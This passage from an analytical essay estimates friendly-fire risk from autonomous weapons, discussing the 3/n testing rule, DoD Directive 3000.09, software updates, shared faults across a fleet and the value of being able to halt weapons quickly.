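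Testers can learn more from a small number of trials by concentrating on dangerous situations. If 1 flight in 100 has a dead transponder, and the weapon holds its fire in 300 independent encounters with such aircraft, its error rate in that situation is below 1 in 100. Dead transponders then cause fewer than 1 mistake in 10,000 flights. The method requires testers to have thought of the situation and to know how common it is. Before the 2003 war, it could have exposed the weakness behind the Tornado shootdown, which testers had already seen. It would probably have missed the ghost tracks, which came from many radars working close together.

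The conditions of a test therefore matter as much as its score. ARI wants Congress to require a standard document before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The document would list the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The proposal sets no error rate, but it would let a buyer see which conditions 30,000 clean encounters had covered.

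An average error rate is of limited use against an enemy who can choose the conditions. If a weapon errs in one situation in 10,000, but the enemy can find that situation and recreate it, the error may happen every day. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to deliberately trigger friendly fire or civilian harm, because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident.

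### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy requires this kind of testing but does not set a numerical target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) keeps the 2012 version's term "unintended engagement", which clearly covers friendly fire by an autonomous weapon.

Its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as well as breakdowns. A forecaster can therefore use this definition without first deciding whether a friendly unit was misidentified because of human error or a malfunction.

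The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never firing. Commanders face the same tradeoff between friendly fire and losses to the enemy when they set firing rules. The directive gives no figure for the acceptable level or for the "sufficient confidence" it requires from testing, and a tester needs both numbers to use the 3/*n* rule.

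There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical limits out of the directive. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, because an interceptor that protects a carrier from missiles can justify more risk than a drone looking for trucks. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so individual programmes may have their own figures. But outsiders have not seen any such figures, so they cannot check a weapon against them.

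Software updates make the arithmetic harder. Strictly, 30,000 clean encounters are evidence only about the version tested. A force that changed the software every month and ran 3,000 new encounters each time could show a failure rate no lower than 1 in 1,000 for any single version. The Department of Defense requires testing after changes to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse, and monitoring to identify when a changed environment makes more tests necessary, but it does not require a full repeat each time. Statistically, this amounts to giving the old results less weight, as with data from a similar weapon. The right weight depends on how much the update changed.

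Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against fast or massed attacks, if they engage objects rather than people. This exemption would probably cover Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode. Such weapons still need realistic testing, and their long histories and human supervision may justify the lighter process. But they also have the clearest record of automated friendly fire.

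How long this text will remain in force is uncertain. The June 2026 memorandum required an update by early September and, according to CSIS, a review every year. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version still appears to be current. Gallego had asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and what measures would offset the risks if it compressed testing. If compressed testing produced a tenth as many clean encounters, the upper bound under the 3/*n* rule would be ten times as high.

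A written requirement also doesn't prove that the tests took place. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that weapons and projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. A forecaster should therefore ask for a weapon's test results rather than assume from the policy that the tests were done.

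### A fault in every copy

The calculations so far treat mistakes as independent. The most serious exception is a shared fault, a defect present in every copy of a weapon, which can dominate the forecast even if it is very unlikely.

In an invented example, a fleet of identical autonomous weapons will have 10,000 encounters with friends during a campaign. Its ordinary error rate is 1 in 10,000, so it should attack about one friend. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the software contains a fault that makes every copy misread 10 per cent of friends, in which case the fleet would attack about 1,000.

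| Source of loss | Chance that it applies | Losses if it does | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shared fault, fleet keeps operating | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shared fault, fleet halted after 100 encounters | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |

Without a halt, the shared fault adds ten times as much to the expected losses as all the ordinary errors combined. Almost no campaign would have losses near the average of 11, because the fleet would attack a few friends at most in 99 campaigns out of 100 and about a thousand in the other. Scharre calls this danger "mass fratricide". A force that judged the weapon by its first several campaigns would very probably see only the small losses.

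Ordinary testing may not help much either. It would easily reveal a fault that made a weapon misidentify a tenth of all friends in every condition, since the chance of missing it in 100 independent test encounters is about 1 in 38,000. A fault of that size that goes undetected must depend on something absent from the tests, such as a new ally's vehicles or an enemy's jamming. More error-free encounters in the conditions already tested would leave the probability of such a fault almost unchanged.

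The 1 per cent also has a different unit of exposure, because it is a proportion of weapon designs rather than encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than 1 per cent of designs have such a fault would take about 300 designs, all used widely enough to reveal it and all free of it. Nobody has such a sample. The 1 per cent could be too low, since the record includes defects that affected many copies of a weapon at once, in the arming screws of American submunitions, Patriot's criteria for missiles and the Navy's IFF software. But those weapons are in the record because something went wrong, and none of their defects is known to have made them misidentify a tenth of all friends.

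In this example, a force has the most control over the halt. Stopping the fleet after 100 encounters reduces the expected losses from the shared fault from 10 to 0.1. Halving the ordinary error rate would reduce expected losses by only 0.5. On these numbers, a reliable way to stop every weapon quickly would prevent far more losses than a better classifier, although a halted fleet also stops defending the force.

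Halting the weapons in time is harder than the table implies. Someone has to notice the losses, recognise that the weapon caused them and reach every copy. Scharre points out that even a supervisor who is watching will need time to understand that a system is misbehaving and decide what to do. On the *Gettysburg* it took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, even though only one ship was involved. If 1,000 weapons each met one friend before the order reached them, the fault would cause about 100 losses, and its contribution to the expected total would rise from 0.1 to 1.

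A force can limit this by fielding the weapon gradually. If only a few copies are active at first, the early encounters happen one after another, and people have time to react before the rest are switched on. The force would need to repeat the gradual fielding after each software update and each move to a new theatre, because either could expose a fault that earlier encounters could not have revealed.
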